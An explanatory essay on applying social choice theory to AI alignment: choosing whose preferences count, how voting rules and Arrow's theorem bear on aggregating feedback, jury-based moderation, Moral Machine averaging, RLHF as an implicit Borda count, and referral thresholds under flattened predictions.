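If the company counts people, 279 million out of 1,110 million, or 25 percent, accept the act. If it averages the countries' acceptance rates, the result is 60 percent. If each country has one vote, the vote is two to one in favor of accepting the act. All three results come from the same error-free predictions.

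Counting people gives everyone an equal say, but A then almost entirely determines the result. Even if everybody in B and C accepted the act, overall acceptance would reach only 28 percent. Averaging across countries protects small ones by giving each citizen of C 100 times the influence of a citizen of A.

The choice also determines how much each prediction error matters. If the company counts people, an error of 10 percentage points in the prediction for A shifts the result by 9 points, while the same error for C shifts it by less than 0.1. If it averages countries, either error shifts the result by 3.3 points.

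In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make such decisions using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Ideally, developers would consider everyone an AI system affects. When that is impossible, they could pick a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. They might give more weight to experienced raters, although democratic voting rules normally treat all voters alike. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that norm should apply to AI.

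Another proposal is to use predicted ratings as votes. A developer would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate each possible reply, generate characteristics for a representative sample of people, and hold a simulated vote. This makes the choice of voters explicit, but the result depends on how well the model predicts individuals' ratings, and current models do this poorly from demographic facts.

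### One set of votes, three winners

The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the choice of voters. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners.

- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
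- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C. Four of C's six supporters then move to A, and A beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities go round in a circle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B as the winner.

A response distribution would record only that 35 percent prefer A, 39 percent B and 26 percent C. That isn't enough to apply any of these rules, since all three use people's lower-ranked choices.

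The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must let one person decide everything if it is to meet three conditions. The rule must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

Votes also leave out how strongly people feel. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between two passionate camps, because both produce a 50–50 result.

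### Majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

Arrow's problem does not arise when there are only two options, such as allowing an act or forbidding it. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. This proof is the best argument for majority rule. The rule's main failure is that a minority whose members always vote together can lose every time, however much is at stake for them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes a related objection, that majority preferences may conflict with individual liberty.

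A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds. It guards against narrow majorities that might be mistaken or short-lived, and it makes a small prediction error less likely to turn a divided public into an apparent mandate. But it favours the default, which applies when neither side reaches the threshold. If 60 percent of people want a medical chatbot to give patients bad news directly and 40 percent want it to leave this to a doctor, a two-thirds rule leaves the developer's default in place.

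A veto for the people most affected stops those with little at stake from outvoting them. This is a strong argument when only one group could be harmed, as with a joke about a minority. The rule fails when both sides could be harmed. If two patients need the same kidney, each could veto giving it to the other, and neither would get it. Someone must also decide who counts as affected, and that is part of the disagreement in disputes over abortion or assisted dying.

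### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues built a program that lets a developer choose openly whose views count. It learns from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The developer fills 12 jury seats by describing the jurors, for example by race, gender or politics. The program draws matching people from the pool, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median. This limits the effect of bad predictions about a few jurors, but not of errors that affect most of them.

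The program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to choose juries and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The people who had rated the original comments were 74 percent White, and the share of non-White members on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as large as in that group. Using these juries instead of the ordinary classifier changed 13.6 percent of decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. The program also made better predictions than the classifier, so some of the changes probably came from that rather than from the choice of jurors.

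The best argument for a chosen jury is that developers already choose one, often without noticing, when they hire people to rate examples. An explicit jury lets others see the choice and object to it. The main danger is that whoever picks the jurors can determine the verdict. The program can calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which is meant to help people understand a verdict but would also help someone who wanted a particular one. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of each jury, and they warn that companies might use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions.

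A predicted jury also lacks the discussion through which real jurors try to reach a unanimous verdict. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors with varied profiles in controversial criminal cases, without deliberation, and found that ideology and affinity drove the simulated jurors' decisions. Models also tend to exaggerate how much political identity determines opinion, so such a jury could look more divided along party lines than a real one.

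Some researchers use "jury" for a panel of AI models. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that such panels scored text best with roughly five to eight members, depending on the task. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combined several models' moral judgments. Combining models' judgments may cancel out some errors, but it doesn't settle which people's judgments should count.

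### Different answers for different communities

A developer can avoid some of these choices by giving each community its own answer. In the three-country example, a single ban gives 831 million people the rule they prefer. If B and C allow the act and only A forbids it, the figure rises to 879 million.

That is the best argument for separate answers, but 200 million people in A still live under a rule they reject, and a minority within a community may be the group that most needs protection. Separate answers also fail when an act crosses borders. Conitzer and colleagues compare giving separate answers to a group of friends splitting up to eat at different restaurants. Friends can do this, but a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and AI systems with different goals could come into conflict.

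### Averaging people's moral preferences

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that turns individual judgments into decisions. It uses data from the Moral Machine and would choose for a self-driving car only when no technical or legal solution was left.

1. About 1.3 million people made 18 million choices between pairs of accidents, or about 14 choices each.
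2. For each person, a program estimated 23 weights for facts such as how many people would die, who they were and whether they were crossing legally. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of these facts.
3. The program averaged everyone's weights into a single set.
4. Faced with a dilemma, the car scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the best.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that after the third step, most common voting rules select the same option. By then, averaging has replaced the population with one set of preferences plus random noise, so little real disagreement remains for the rules to handle differently. The decision to average therefore matters more than the choice of voting rule.

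In tests, the system picked the same option as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. Averaging lost little by that standard, but the test used models of people rather than their actual votes. Fourteen choices may also be too few to model a person well. In a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the estimated models produced the right winner only 84.3 percent of the time.

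Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, argue that averaging is unfair to minorities. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they always agree, and at 180 degrees they never do. The averaged weights form a third arrow between the two, and the minority's share of victories in disputed cases is

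(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

For a minority of 30 percent, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the fraction it wins shrinks as the groups grow further apart. It still does better than under a majority vote on each case, which it would always lose.

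That advantage disappears if people exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one person thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others think it deserves 6. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the first person lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they want. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30 percent minority, stable outcomes exist until the angle reaches about 155 degrees.

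This objection is weaker against using predictions from ordinary surveys, because respondents have little reason to exaggerate. They would have one once they knew their answers controlled an AI. The assumption that everyone in a group agrees is also extreme, although Feffer and colleagues say the problem doesn't depend on it.

The alternatives also have faults. Taking the median of each weight removes a person's incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. If a randomly chosen person decides, the minority wins exactly 30 percent of disputes and nobody has a reason to lie, but life-and-death decisions are left to chance. Feffer and colleagues think better voting rules can't replace discussion between the groups.

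### The voting rule inside post-training

Developers already use a voting rule when they train models on human feedback, although they may not think of it as one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls it a "hidden ballot". Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, standard training ranks replies by a form of the Borda count. In the 23-person example, it would favour C, which has the fewest first places. The Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Supporters see this as compromise, but critics think it favours bland replies.

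The Borda count can also favor an answer for appearing twice, a flaw that matters for generated text. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer reply X to reply Y, so X wins. The developer then adds Z, a slightly worse wording of Y. The 52 rank the replies X, Y, Z and the other 48 rank them Y, Z, X. Y now beats X by 148 points to 104, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that a reward model can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first, because the same parameters must fit many other comparisons. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

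Some developers deliberately discard minority views. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) treats opinions that differ from the majority's as noise. It describes this as wrong for debates about opinion but often reasonable for removing toxic content. Yet Gordon and colleagues found that raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time about whether a comment was toxic.

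A model may also have to choose a rule for combining people's preferences during a conversation. Suppose three friends rate one restaurant 10, 10 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 6. The first restaurant wins if the model adds the ratings, but the second wins if it protects the least satisfied friend. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studies how language models handle conflicts like this, where two established rules lead to different choices. It separates a model's ability to apply a given rule from the question of who may choose the rule when the users haven't.

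### How flattened predictions change a decision

The remaining option is for the AI to refer contested cases to a responsible person, for example whenever a model predicts that fewer than 70 percent of people agree. That person still needs a way to decide, and the rule works only if the model identifies contested cases accurately.

Suppose a group splits 60–40 in favour of an act, but a model predicts 85–15.

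| Rule | Result with the real split | Result with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Allow | Allow |
| Two-thirds majority | Don't allow | Allow |
| Veto if a third of the group objects | Veto | No veto |
| Referral below 70 percent agreement | Ask a person | Act without asking |

The error doesn't change the decision under simple majority rule, because the model still correctly predicts which side wins. But each of the rules meant to protect people who disagree fails because of it.

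The same flattening would affect many other questions. A 60–40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1, and an 85–15 split means odds of 5.67 to 1, which is 1.5 raised to the power of 4.28. If the model raised the odds of every majority to that power, it would predict 70 percent agreement when real agreement was 55 percent. The AI would then act without asking on every question with real agreement between 55 and 70 percent, which is three quarters of the range in which it should ask.

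The developer could compensate by raising the threshold to a predicted 97 percent. But for a group whose opinions the model predicts accurately, the AI would ask about almost everything, so one threshold can't suit both groups. If the threshold stays at 70 percent, the AI will most often fail to ask for the groups whose disagreement the model understates most. In Ziaei's tests of a survey-trained model, those were Nigerians, Ethiopians and Kenyans.

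It might also help for an AI to refer a case when several models disagree or when rewording the question changes the answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when people disagreed about how to classify a text, models also disagreed more with one another, and most models were more likely to change their answers after small changes to the prompt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators disagreed.

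These signs come from disagreement among a few annotators, not between social groups. If several models learned the same stereotype of Nigerians, they could agree with one another and all be wrong. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that in health care cases, models departed systematically from people on consequential decisions, where a missed referral would do the most harm.

A developer could check the referral rule by randomly picking some cases in which the AI did not ask and polling a small sample of each affected group. If the model had predicted an 85–15 split and the real one was 60–40, a poll of even 50 randomly chosen people would usually reveal the error.
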